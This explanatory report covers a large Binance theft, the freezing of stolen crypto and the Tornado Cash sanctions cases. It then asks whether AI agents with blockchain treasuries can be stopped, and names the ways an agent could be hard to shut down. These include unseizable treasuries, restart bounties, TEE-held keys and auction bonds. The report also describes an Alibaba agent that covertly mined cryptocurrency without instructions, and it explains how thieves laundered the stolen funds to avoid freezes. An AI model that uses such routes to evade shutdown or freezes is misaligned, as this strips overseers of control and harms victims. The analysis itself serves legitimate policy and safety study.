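The frozen share of the stolen money is 42% by TRM Labs' count, 44% by Elliptic's and about 48% by Binance's. Binance's figure of $3 billion frozen may be Elliptic's $2.85 billion rounded up, or it may include coins that other chains had blocked. The statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Binance confirms record $6.3 bn crypto hack* gives no breakdown.

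The $2.4 billion figure in TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) covers only ether and bitcoin. Bitquery and Elliptic counted more kinds of asset, which helps explain why both put the thieves' holdings above $3 billion in the first week. The XRP alone was worth well over $200 million.

Falling prices also reduced the dollar value of the stolen funds. TRM Labs valued them at $6.36 billion at the time of the theft and $6.23 billion at the time of publication, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). The drop continued in November. Reported dollar values imply that a bitcoin was worth about $81,000 at the time of the theft and about $64,500 three weeks later, when the thieves were mixing their coins.

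That fall of about a fifth explains much of the apparent loss in Elliptic's second count. The unfrozen money was worth about $3.6 billion on the night of the theft. If all of it had lost a fifth of its value, about $2.9 billion would have remained, but Elliptic could find only $2.35 billion. The difference of about half a billion dollars could include coins that Elliptic lost track of, the cost of exchanging coins, and money the thieves had cashed out, though Elliptic thought they had cashed out very little.

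The frozen stablecoins kept their value in the meantime. About 55% of the money Elliptic could still locate on 20 November was frozen, although nobody had frozen any more since its first count.

### What it cost to avoid the issuers

The thieves tried to exchange their USDT before Tether could freeze it. They sold some to market makers (trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell) and used some as collateral to borrow ether from the lending service Aave. TRM Labs, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, described this as a race against the freezes.

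According to The Paypers, Tether said that its freeze kept the attackers from transferring, swapping or laundering the funds, which is true only of the $1.57 billion it caught. The freeze did not cover the USDT that the attackers had already converted to ether.

Borrowing is an expensive way to exchange one currency for another, because the lender requires collateral worth more than the loan. A thief who deposits $100 in USDT, borrows $75 in ether and never repays would lose $25. Selling the USDT avoids that loss, but a large, hurried sale usually gets a worse price. The thieves also lost money when the price of ether then fell, which they would have avoided by keeping the USDT, provided nobody froze it.

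These costs were clearly worth paying, since frozen USDT was worthless to the thieves. It isn't clear how much they exchanged in time. The 420,000 ether that TRM Labs traced to them presumably includes both ether taken directly from Binance and ether bought with stolen tokens.

### Changing the rules to recover native coins

Polygon, a blockchain with its own validators, did more to freeze the stolen funds than Ethereum or Bitcoin. Thieves had taken 46.63 million of its native coin, POL, from Binance, and another 23.86 million had been stolen from the betting site Polymarket at around the same time. At both companies' request, every block producer on Polygon added the thieves' addresses to a list of senders whose transactions it would leave out of blocks, as CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL Stolen* reports.

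On Ethereum, a filter that only some block producers apply causes a short delay. On Polygon all of them applied it, so the delay could last indefinitely. A single producer willing to include the blocked transactions could have ended it, and somebody seems to have tried to find one. An attempted transaction offered a fee of about 219,450 POL, and Polygon also reported that someone had offered validators cash. The filter also didn't cover every route a transaction could take, and producers' software read the list only when it started up.

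Polygon therefore proposed a hard fork. At a fixed block, the new software would set the balances of five addresses to zero and credit the same amounts to recovery addresses belonging to Binance and Polymarket. The proposal covered only POL. Polygon called it an extreme measure that should not become common practice. The fork still needed testing and the validators' support.

The proposed Polygon fork resembles the one that emptied The DAO, but it has one practical advantage over any attempt to recover Binance's ether. Polygon's block producers were already stopping the stolen coins from moving, so the list of addresses would still be correct when the new software took effect. Ethereum and Bitcoin have no comparable way to hold coins in place before a fork.

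The Block's report of 6 November and its follow-up two weeks later mention no proposal for a rule change to recover the stolen ether or bitcoin. If anyone made one, it attracted little attention. The thieves left more time for such a proposal than the Bybit thieves had, though nobody could have known in advance that they would wait. They left the bitcoin taken directly from Binance untouched for at least three weeks, and much of the ether was in only five wallets before they moved it.

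The case for a rescue was also weak, as it had been after the Bybit theft. Binance had set aside more than $6.34 billion to cover the losses, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*, and had replaced virtually all of the stolen assets within about a week.

### What has happened to the money since

By 6 November the thieves had used more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains and made 65,000 transactions. They had turned about $124 million of other coins, including about $50 million in XRP, into bitcoin. They had also mixed, swapped or moved nearly all of the stolen SOL, Solana's native coin.

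The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026) reports that the thieves later moved around 488,000 ether, then worth $860 million, out of the five wallets. They sent most of it to new addresses and exchanged about $70 million worth for bitcoin. By 20 November they had also put at least 2,310 bitcoin through transactions that combine many users' coins to hide who received which.

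Even so, Elliptic judged that the thieves had cashed out very little. Coins that nobody can freeze can be hard to turn into ordinary money, because exchanges and other businesses can refuse them. Gibson Dunn, Binance's law firm, has identified about 26,000 addresses holding stolen assets, and exchanges can check deposits against that list. Elliptic expects the thieves to turn to private brokers and Chinese laundering networks instead.

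Returning the frozen money has also been slow. On 18 November, the Abu Dhabi court issued a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion and allowed Binance to send legal notices to the thieves' addresses as blockchain transactions. Coin Insider's *Court Allows Blockchain Notices in Binance Recovery Case* explains that such a notice does not stop whoever has the private key from sending bitcoin.

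The order had more effect on the issuers. Binance said further orders would allow companies to return what they had frozen. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*, based on a copy of the order, reports that Circle and 17 other companies may unfreeze, destroy or reissue the tokens only with the court's permission or if a US order requires it. Five days later the US Justice Department filed its own claim to the USDC. About $825 million is subject to both proceedings, and the Abu Dhabi order gives priority to US orders if the two conflict.

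Binance may also have to give up any coins it recovers from Arbitrum One. According to Coin Insider, its proposal to ARB holders would require it to keep those coins separate during the court proceedings and surrender them if a court finds that they belong to someone else.

### What would differ with an AI agent

Each layer would have had the same technical ability to freeze this money if an AI agent had held it. An agent could probably have carried out the laundering too. Elliptic found that the laundering was clearly automated but saw no sign of an AI agent making decisions, so ordinary software may be enough to spread money over thousands of wallets.

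If an AI agent used its own treasury to pay for a cyberattack, the response would probably be much slower than it was after the Binance theft. Binance could see unintended transfers leaving its own wallets, and the public ledger showed where the money went. The agent's payments might each look like an ordinary purchase. Investigators would first have to discover the attack and then connect it to an address.

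Anyone trying to freeze an AI agent's funds would also have a harder time persuading others to act if the agent had earned the money lawfully. Binance could ask for its money back after the largest theft in the history of cryptocurrency, and four issuers, Arbitrum's council and Polygon's block producers all agreed to intervene. Nobody could ask for the return of money an agent had earned lawfully, and people might disagree over whether the agent had done anything wrong.

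The size of the theft helped the issuers in another way, because even well-prepared thieves couldn't exchange all of their stablecoins before the freezes. An agent with $50,000 in USDC could swap all of it for ether in one transaction, at little cost. The share frozen after the Binance theft is therefore probably higher than the share issuers could freeze if an agent held a small sum and expected a freeze.

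## Whom can courts and sanctions reach when a contract has no operator?

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, using contracts that nobody controls. The contracts kept working, but most users left, the website went offline, and prosecutors in two countries charged its founders. Similarly, if an AI agent kept its treasury in an immutable contract, courts would probably be able to reach the people and companies connected to the contract but not to shut it down.

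### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash consists mainly of pools that each accept deposits of one fixed size. To hide the origin of 100 ether, a user generates a secret number and sends the ether to the 100-ether pool with a cryptographic fingerprint of that number. Later the user sends the pool a proof that they know the secret number for one of its stored fingerprints, without revealing which one. The pool then sends 100 ether to any address the user chooses. An observer has to guess which depositor is withdrawing, which gets harder as the number of depositors grows.

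A new address has no ether for the transaction fee, and sending it some could reveal the link the user wants to hide. Many users therefore rely on a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal and keeps part of it as a fee.

The developers launched the service in 2019 and in 2020 gave up their power to change the pools. Holders of a token named TORN can vote on optional features but can't alter the pools.

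The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) reports that the service was used to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Prosecutors later put the criminal money at more than $1 billion. The sanctions barred Americans, and anyone in the United States, from transactions involving Tornado Cash's property. The Treasury's list included the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of them immutable.

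### Why the Fifth Circuit ruled against the Treasury

Six users sued. One of them had used Tornado Cash to donate anonymously to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers. A district court sided with the Treasury in 2023, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) turns on the word "property". A 1977 law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the court reasoned as follows:

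1. Property is something that somebody can own, and owners can normally keep others from using what they own.
2. Nobody can change, remove or control the pool contracts, so nobody can keep anyone from using them. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.
3. Nobody can own these contracts, so they are not property and the Treasury can't block them.

The Treasury pointed out that its regulations count "contracts" and "services" of any kind as property. The Fifth Circuit answered that a contract needs two parties, and an immutable smart contract has nobody on the other side. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but the Fifth Circuit noted that a vending machine's owner can unplug it. It also held that services involve human effort, whereas the pools are tools that people use.

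The opinion describes the code correctly but overstates the pools' independence. It states that smart contracts do not require validators, but a withdrawal happens only if a validator includes it in a block. This mistake probably didn't affect the result, since including a transaction doesn't make a validator the contract's owner.

The ruling's protection is also limited. It concerns the pools' code, and the ether inside them can still belong to somebody. The Lazarus Group was under separate sanctions, so its deposits remained blocked property under the law even though no one could stop a withdrawal. The judges left open whether Tornado Cash as an organisation is an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction. Their decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and they invited Congress to update the law if it wants different results.

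The ruling does little to protect contracts with an upgrade key. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's commentary, notes that many projects keep some control over their services, and that the court's reasoning would seem not to apply to them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* adds that some legislation requires organisations run through smart contracts to keep those contracts upgradeable, which may expose them to sanctions. Developers who want to avoid sanctions therefore have a reason to give up the keys they would need to fix a bug or stop a harmful agent.

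The Treasury lifted its sanctions against Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* quotes its explanation, which cites "novel legal and policy issues" without conceding that the sanctions were unlawful. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the Treasury argued that this made the lawsuit moot, and the users objected that it was trying to escape a judgment. The district court agreed with the users in April 2025 and barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions.

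### What happened to the founders

Unlike the contracts, the founders could be arrested, tried and sanctioned.

| Founder | Criminal case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Storm | Convicted in New York in August 2025 on one count of three | Awaiting a ruling on the conviction; retrial on the other two counts set for 26 April 2027 |
| Alexey Pertsev | Convicted of money laundering in the Netherlands in May 2024 and sentenced to five years and four months | Appealed; left custody under electronic monitoring in February 2025 |
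| Roman Semenov | Indicted in the United States in August 2023 | No trial; still under sanctions after March 2025 |

The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the charges of conspiracy to launder money or conspiracy to violate sanctions, each of which carries up to 20 years. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, prosecutors allege in the laundering charge that Storm knowingly helped criminals hide stolen cryptocurrency, and in the sanctions charge that he kept operating Tornado Cash after the sanctions. In March 2026 Storm was free on $2 million bail.

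Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Prosecutors nevertheless asked for a retrial in October 2026. Judge Katherine Polk Failla chose the later date, and she had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal when the Swiss news site cvj.ch published *Tornado Cash*. Storm's lawyers have also cited a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about an internet provider whose customers infringed copyright. The justices held unanimously that a provider isn't liable merely for knowing about the infringement. It must intend the infringement, for example by encouraging it or tailoring its service to it.

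Pertsev had less success with the argument that the software ran by itself. The Dutch court held that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it and that they were responsible for the result. It reasoned that if Pertsev had wanted a way to act against abuse, he should have built one in. The Fifth Circuit treated the lack of control as a reason why the contracts couldn't be property, while the Dutch judges treated it as part of what the developers had done wrong. These conclusions are compatible because one concerns the status of code and the other the guilt of a person. Together they mean that giving up control can protect a contract from sanctions even though its author may still go to prison.

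OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, removed Tornado Cash from its list but kept Semenov and eight Ethereum addresses it attributes to him.

Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service, was a simpler legal case because one man ran it. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Sterlingov disputed that he was the operator, whereas the Tornado Cash dispute was over what its known builders were responsible for.

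### How far did use fall?

Estimates of the drop range from 72% to more than 90%, largely because researchers chose different baselines. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared averages for Ethereum from before and after the sanctions, up to December 2023. Weekly transactions fell by 72%, deposits by 74% (from about 1,184 to 307) and withdrawals by 69%. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits had fallen by about 83% by the start of October 2022.

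Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report a drop of more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains. Their baseline for Ethereum, more than 3,800 deposits a week, is too high to be the average for the whole period before the sanctions. At that rate, there would have been around 500,000 deposits by August 2022, but their table lists only 201,751 up to June 2025. The New York Fed's average fits that table much better.

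The two studies also differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Brownworth and colleagues found that, after an initial wave of withdrawals, balances in all but the 100-ether pool rose above their earlier averages. The table in Cristodaro and colleagues' study is again more consistent with Brownworth and colleagues' finding. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) likewise reported that the amount of ether deposited in August 2024 was about two thirds of the earlier level.

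Far fewer people were therefore using Tornado Cash, but those who remained left a lot of money in it. Some had kept using it from the start of the sanctions. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million at the time.

Lifting the sanctions made little difference at first. Cristodaro and colleagues found that Tornado Cash activity on Ethereum stayed in the low hundreds of transactions a week until their data ended on 19 June 2025. That was only three months after the delisting, and Storm was still awaiting trial, so the data can't show whether users would return once the legal risk had passed.

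Neither study can separate the effects of several changes that happened at once in August 2022. The website disappeared, some exchanges blocked Tornado Cash's addresses, wallets displayed warnings or cut off access, and some node services refused to pass on transactions. Block producers also filtered transactions, but this probably mattered least because it caused only short delays. Tornado Cash hides each user among the others, so each user who left also made it less private for the rest.

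An agent that spends its own treasury needs neither other users nor a website, so sanctions would not make its contract less useful. The fall in Tornado Cash's use is therefore a poor guide to how sanctions would affect such an agent, though a better one for an agent that has to attract customers or donations. Tornado Cash's token, TORN, lost about 60% of its market value within days of the sanctions announcement, and an agent that raises money by selling its own token could suffer a similar loss.

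### Rule of code and rule of law

The legal scholars Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers analyse such systems by contrasting the rule of law with the "rule of code". Under the rule of law, a person can break a rule, and a court then decides the consequences, with room for circumstances and appeals. Under the rule of code, software prevents some actions and carries out others automatically. A Tornado Cash pool pays anyone with a valid proof, whether the ether came from a salary or a theft, and no judge can grant an exception.

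De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers also call conduct "alegal" when existing law neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids it. In *Van Loon*, for example, the judges considered the Treasury's worries about money laundering legitimate, but found that a 1977 law gave the Treasury no power over code without an owner.

The three scholars argue that governments can still regulate such systems indirectly, through the people who build, maintain and govern them. That is roughly what happened to Tornado Cash, but the sanctions were blunt and also deterred people who wanted privacy for lawful reasons. Indirect regulation works less well if an agent no longer needs its builder and its other helpers are numerous and anonymous.

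### Who is the operator of an agent?

Financial regulation usually applies to whoever operates a service. Allen and colleagues cite 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, under which exchangers and administrators of virtual currency count as money transmitters but users do not. An agent that spends its own ether on computing resembles a user. If it swapped coins for customers, it would resemble an exchanger, and somebody would have to register the business and check the customers' identities.

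It is hard to say who operates Costanza, the agent whose builder can't turn it off. The builder wrote the rules but no longer has control, donors provide money but make no decisions, and whoever takes the bounty runs the model for only one round. When the Fifth Circuit discussed ownership, its concern was who can change or unplug the system. If that person is the operator, Costanza may not have one. The Dutch court's reasoning would point to the builder.

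A court can hold someone liable without finding an operator. The table lists people who might be liable, judging by the Tornado Cash cases and general principles of US law.

| Who | Conduct that could create liability | What would make a case harder |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Designing the agent for a crime; promoting it or profiting from it after learning of one | A lawful purpose and no involvement since release |
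| Funder | Paying for a known crime; sending money to a sanctioned person through the agent | A small donation with no knowledge of the agent's plans |
| Host | Continuing to serve the agent after a court order, or with the aim of helping it commit a crime | Not knowing what runs on a rented machine |
| Model provider | Knowingly supplying an agent that works for a sanctioned group | An openly downloadable model, which the agent can use without the provider's involvement |
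| Person paid to act | Running the model, submitting transactions or doing errands while aware of the purpose | Seeing only one small, ordinary-looking task |

Knowledge and intent matter in most of these rows, but the Treasury can impose civil penalties for sanctions breaches even on people who didn't know they were dealing with a sanctioned party. Its 2022 prohibition covered any "funds, goods, or services" provided to or for the benefit of Tornado Cash. Similar wording in sanctions against an agent's owner could reach donors, hosts and paid helpers.

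It is less clear whether the Treasury could sanction an agent itself. The law applies to persons and entities, and an agent without an owner has no obvious nationality. But US law also allows the government to bring a forfeiture case against property connected to a crime without charging anyone. A court could therefore declare an agent's ether forfeited even if nobody owned the agent. If the ether was in a contract with no privileged functions, though, no one could carry out the order.

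Some harmful conduct may not be a crime, or may not be the crime prosecutors charge. On 16 November 2026 a New York judge acquitted two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of fraud. They had used a flaw in Ethereum software to take about $25 million from automated trading programs. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that wire fraud requires a false statement about something important, and that the judge found none in the brothers' transactions. If an agent made money the same way, prosecutors would have trouble convicting its builder of wire fraud, even if they could prove that the builder had planned it.

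### Exchanges and the way into ordinary money

Courts can control native coins held at an exchange in a way they otherwise can't. When an agent deposits ether at an exchange such as Coinbase, the ether moves to an address whose private key belongs to the exchange. The exchange can then freeze the deposit or hand it over under a court order, much as a bank can with an account. In the United States and many other countries, the exchange must also identify its customers, and it can check the deposit's blockchain history against lists of stolen or sanctioned funds.

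Marino and Juels write that authorities can also exert control through cryptocurrency ATMs, sellers of goods and companies that keep private keys for customers. An agent could seek out businesses with lax identity checks or pay a person to open an account in their own name. That person would have to trust the agent and would risk prosecution.

But an agent may never need ordinary money. It could get cryptocurrency from donations, payment for its work or mining. Marino and Juels describe an agent under development at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. An agent could then spend its coins, without ever using an exchange, on computing, data and access to AI models, all of which some sellers offer for stablecoins or native coins.

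The sellers usually still need exchanges, because they pay for electricity and wages in ordinary money. Suppose a hosting company accepts ether from an agent and deposits it at an exchange. The exchange sees an established business with a verified account, so the payment looks like any other income unless investigators have already connected the agent's address to a crime. If they have, the exchange may refuse the deposit, which would give the hosting company a strong reason to drop the agent as a customer.

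An agent that has only cryptocurrency is limited in what it can buy. Most landlords, employers and sellers of physical goods deal in ordinary money, and a delivery needs a recipient and an address. But an agent whose only goal is to keep running needs little besides computing and a model. To cut it off, authorities would have to find the companies that supply its computing and model.

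## If nobody can stop the treasury, can the agent that spends it still be stopped?

In most cases it can, because whoever controls the computer that runs the agent's model can switch it off.

Allen and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". People call a smart contract autonomous because outsiders can't easily tamper with it or shut it down, but they call an AI agent autonomous because it acts on what it perceives and has learned instead of following fixed rules. A wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous in either sense. It lets the agent pay without a person approving each payment, which a bank account with a programming interface could also do.

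### Why the model runs outside the contract

A contract could in principle run a neural network, which is only arithmetic, but every validator would have to repeat the whole calculation. Costanza's model, Hermes 4 70B, has about 70 billion parameters and needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces.

Even very small neural networks usually run off the blockchain. The agent that Suzuki built on Solana's test network has only 416 weights, but an ordinary computer runs them and sends the chain a proof of about 1.5 kilobytes. Suzuki also kept the weights off the chain because they are calculated from the agent's private key and have to stay secret, and a public chain would reveal them.

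Allen and colleagues describe three main ways for a contract to check an answer from an outside machine:

- **Hardware.** A proof from a TEE costs little. On Nvidia's protected graphics processors, the slowdown is under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.
- **Mathematical proof.** The machine produces a proof that the contract can check without trusting any hardware. In one benchmark, this took around a minute for networks with about 18 million parameters, which is roughly 1/4,000 of the size of Costanza's model.
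- **Deposit and dispute.** Somebody posts an answer with a deposit, and others have a limited time to challenge it. The contract asks both sides for the state of the computation at the halfway point, continues with the half in which they disagree, and repeats this until a single step is left, which it can run itself. A trillion steps take about 40 rounds. The difficulty with AI models is that different processors round numbers slightly differently, so two honest runs may disagree.

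For a large language model, hardware is by far the cheapest of these, but the agent then depends on the companies that make the processors.

### What one decision needs

An agent whose treasury is in a contract of this kind needs five things for every decision:

- **A model.** If a company hosts the model, the company can refuse to serve the agent. If the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy.
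- **Input.** The agent needs prices, messages or a record of what it did before. Whoever supplies these can stop.
- **A machine.** Somebody has to own it, power it and leave the program running.
- **An accepted proof.** The contract has to recognise the evidence as valid.
- **A fee.** Validators charge for including the transaction, and the machine's owner usually wants to be paid as well.

An agent with an ordinary wallet doesn't need the proof, because a signature from its private key is enough.

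Anyone who withholds one of the five can stop the agent. Suppose each is available on 99% of days, independently of the others. All five would be available together on about 95% of days, so the agent would be unable to act on about 18 days a year even if its treasury were perfectly safe.

### A protected machine can still lose power

Security engineers distinguish three properties of a computer system. Integrity means nobody has tampered with it, confidentiality means outsiders can't read its secrets, and availability means it works when someone needs it. Allen and colleagues credit blockchains with integrity and unusually good availability, but most blockchains are public and offer no confidentiality. A TEE is designed for integrity and confidentiality but not availability.

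One example is tee_hee_he, an agent built by people from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots to prove that no human was secretly writing its posts on X. They gave the program the password to an email account. Inside a TEE, the program changed that password, took over the X account, removed the account's phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other session. It also generated an Ethereum key that never left the TEE. The machine had no administrator login, so its owners could not read the passwords or post as the agent.

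The builders could still turn the agent off. As Nous Research puts it, "we can simply pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it". They had also arranged for the program to reveal the account's credentials after seven days, so that they could recover the account or give it to another agent.

The model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its questions to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models, and the builders say they trusted OpenRouter to run the queries faithfully. OpenRouter could have silenced the agent by refusing its requests, or changed its behaviour by returning different answers. X could also have suspended the agent's account.

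A TEE's secrecy also has limits. Allen and colleagues explain that designers gave up some protection against physical attacks to make the TEEs now common in servers faster. These TEEs always encrypt identical data the same way, and an attack called TEE.Fail exploits this with a device attached to the machine's memory. An earlier flaw, ÆPIC Leak, let attackers extract secrets and forge the processor's signed statements using only software. Nothing in the design would also prevent the manufacturer from helping a spy agency produce valid statements for a fake machine.

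A skilled host might therefore be able to copy an agent's private key and seize its treasury, but any host can unplug the machine. If the only copy of the key is inside the TEE and the builder has arranged no way to restore it, switching off the machine leaves the ether at an address nobody has the key to. Investigators who stop such an agent before recovering its ether may make it impossible to repay its victims.

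### Unchangeable programs with one operator

Suzuki's agent separates the treasury from the decision-maker almost perfectly. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the agent's programs. The agent's balance is in an account with no private key. Only the program can reduce it, by a fixed charge of 0.00001 SOL for each step the agent takes, so the operator can't withdraw the money. The coins are worthless test coins, but the same programs would protect real ones.

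The agent nevertheless continues only under four conditions:

1. Solana's test network has to keep producing blocks. Its operator may also reset the network.
2. The balance has to stay above 0.01 SOL. In a run of 168 steps it fell from 0.012 to 0.01032 SOL, which leaves enough for 32 more steps. When Suzuki drained another agent's account below the limit, the program rejected that agent's next step.
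3. A machine has to calculate each step and prove that it did so correctly.
4. A designated oracle has to sign the input for each step.

The operator controls the third and fourth conditions. The only machine with the agent's key belongs to the operator, who also holds the oracle's key and pays the network's fees. Either stopping the machine or withholding the oracle's signature would halt the agent, whatever its balance.

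Giving up the power to change the programs has made a permanent halt more likely in one respect. The program accepts signatures only from the oracle registered when the agent was created, and it has no function for replacing that oracle. If the operator lost the oracle's key, the agent could never take another step. Before 2 August, Suzuki could have fixed this with an upgrade.

The agent is harmless. Its weights are random, fixed and untrained, and it outputs only five numbers. It is good evidence of how the layers fit together, but not of how hard it would be to stop a capable agent whose operator wanted to keep it running.

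### Costanza has no off switch but many dependencies

Costanza avoids the most obvious weakness of the two previous agents, which is dependence on a particular machine. aruss describes it as an agent that runs as a smart contract on Base, though the contract contains only the treasury and the rules. In each round, the contract holds a reverse auction to choose who runs the model, Hermes 4 70B. The lowest bidder runs it on a machine with an Intel TEE and a protected Nvidia processor, and sends back the answer with proof from the hardware. The model can donate money, invest it, change the commission for referrals or do nothing. The contract carries out the choice and pays the bidder.

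The contract holds the money, so an auction winner can't steal it. There are also no secrets to protect, so Costanza needs its TEE only for integrity. It relies on the auction for availability.

An attacker could silence Costanza by winning the auction and then not running the model. To discourage this, the winner forfeits a bond if no valid answer arrives. Suppose there is one auction a day, the first bond is b, and the bond rises by 10% after each missed day. An attacker who blocks n days in a row then loses b + 1.1b + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹b = 10b(1.1ⁿ − 1).

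| Days blocked in a row | Bond on the last day | Total lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.8b | 9.5b |
| 30 | 16b | 164b |
| 60 | 277b | about 3,000b |
| 90 | 4,830b | about 53,000b |

With a first bond of $20, a month of silence would cost about $3,300 and three months more than $1 million. A government or a determined company could easily afford a short silence, but hardly anyone would pay for a year.

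An attacker could save money by not blocking every day. If the bond drops back to b after a successful round, blocking six days out of seven costs about 7.7b a week. Over four weeks, the attacker would block 24 of 28 days for about 31b, compared with 134b for all 28. Costanza would then act only once a week, which matters little for an agent that gives to charity but would ruin one that trades.

A change in firmware, the basic software that starts a machine, could stop Costanza even if nobody deliberately forfeits a bond. The proof from an Intel TEE includes a fingerprint of the machine's software and information about its firmware. A contract can't determine whether an unfamiliar fingerprint belongs to a trustworthy machine, so it has to check the fingerprint against a list of accepted ones. On a rented machine, the cloud provider usually supplies the firmware and occasionally updates it,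 for example to fix a security flaw.

If all the fingerprints on the list came from one provider and an update changed them, the contract would reject every answer from the updated machines, even though the model and the rest of the program were the same. The provider would pay nothing and might cause this without knowing that Costanza exists. Auction winners would forfeit their bonds, and others would soon stop bidding. The rising bond would make recovery harder, since after 30 missed days an honest bidder would have to risk more than 17b. A list with several providers would make this less likely.

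It therefore matters whether anyone can add a fingerprint to the list. The launch post denies that the builder has an off switch, but it doesn't settle this question. A routine security update could end Costanza permanently if nobody can change the list. But anyone who can add to it could approve a program that chooses to do nothing in every round, which would amount to an off switch. It is hard to give someone the power to repair the agent without also giving them the power to stop it, unless the contract gives others time to object.

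Costanza has further weaknesses that involve neither the auction nor the hardware:

- Donors can send it messages, and a persuasive one might lead the model to give away money it needs for future rounds. The builder accepts that manipulation could produce poor donations but argues that it could do nothing worse. If the contract places no limit on donations, however, enough of them would leave nothing to pay for the next round.
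- Base's sequencer could ignore a winner's answer, and the deadline might pass before forced inclusion got it onto the chain.
- The holders of Base's upgrade keys could take or freeze the treasury.

The builder's claim is still stronger than most, because no single host can stop Costanza by switching off a machine. Someone else can win the next auction.

### Four agents compared

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, added reproduction to a similar combination of TEEs and tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, sell tokens to pay for their operation, and create successors. Some survived in the market and others died out. Some also changed their views after contact with social media, a change their creators had not planned. Suzuki notes that Spore.fun keeps each agent's key in a TEE and so depends on the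 hardware manufacturer.

| Agent | Who can spend the money | Where the decisions are made | What could stop it | Who could restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tee_hee_he | The program in the TEE | One machine, with a model reached through OpenRouter | Unplugging the machine; a refusal by OpenRouter | The builders, though the ether may be lost with the key |
| Spore.fun's agents | The programs in the TEEs | Language models | Running out of money; loss of the TEEs | Anyone with money, if the keys and machines still exist |
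| Suzuki's agent | Nobody; the program deducts a fixed charge | The operator's machine | The operator; the oracle; an empty account; a network reset | Only someone with the agent's key |
| Costanza | The contract, following the model's choice | The machine of whoever wins the round | No bidders; rejected proofs; an empty treasury; changes to Base | Anyone with an accepted machine |

The four agents are experiments, and none is known to have faced a serious attempt to shut it down. The entries for what could stop them are based on how the agents work, not on recorded attacks. *Self-Sovereign Agent* likewise describes agents that can sustain themselves without people as an emerging prospect that still faces technical barriers.

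### Can anyone wake a sleeping agent?

A defender of the word "unstoppable" could reply that an agent on a blockchain is never really stopped. In a paper that imagines a future standard for inheriting agents from dead owners, Hu and Fangting argue that such an agent can go bankrupt but can't die. Its account remains on the chain, and anyone can revive the agent with a payment, even decades later.

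There is some evidence that an agent can survive interruptions. During Suzuki's main test run, which lasted 2.36 days, the agent's machine had to be restarted twice. Each time, the agent continued from the last state recorded on the chain, and the program rejected none of its steps. Suzuki also warns that nothing prevents a stranger from topping up a harmful agent's account.

But money is only one of the five things a decision needs. If the operator of Suzuki's agent deleted its private key, donations would keep arriving at an account that nobody could ever use again. The same is true of an agent whose key was in a TEE that no longer exists. In both cases the agent is permanently stopped, even though its treasury remains.

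Costanza would be much easier to restart, because its money and rules are on a public chain, its model's weights can be downloaded, and its design requires no secret key. A stranger could restart it years after its last round if the contract still accepted a machine somebody could obtain. That condition becomes harder to meet over time, as manufacturers stop supporting old processors and providers replace old firmware. The agent could return after decades only if somebody had kept suitable hardware in working order.

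The treasury can make a stop less likely to last, even though it makes no decisions. As long as Costanza's contract has money, it offers a bounty to whoever runs the next round. Because nobody can seize that money, the bounty for restarting the agent would remain open to hosts in other countries even if a court ordered one host to stop. A larger bounty would attract people willing to take a larger risk. Emptying the treasury would remove the bounty, but donors could refill it.

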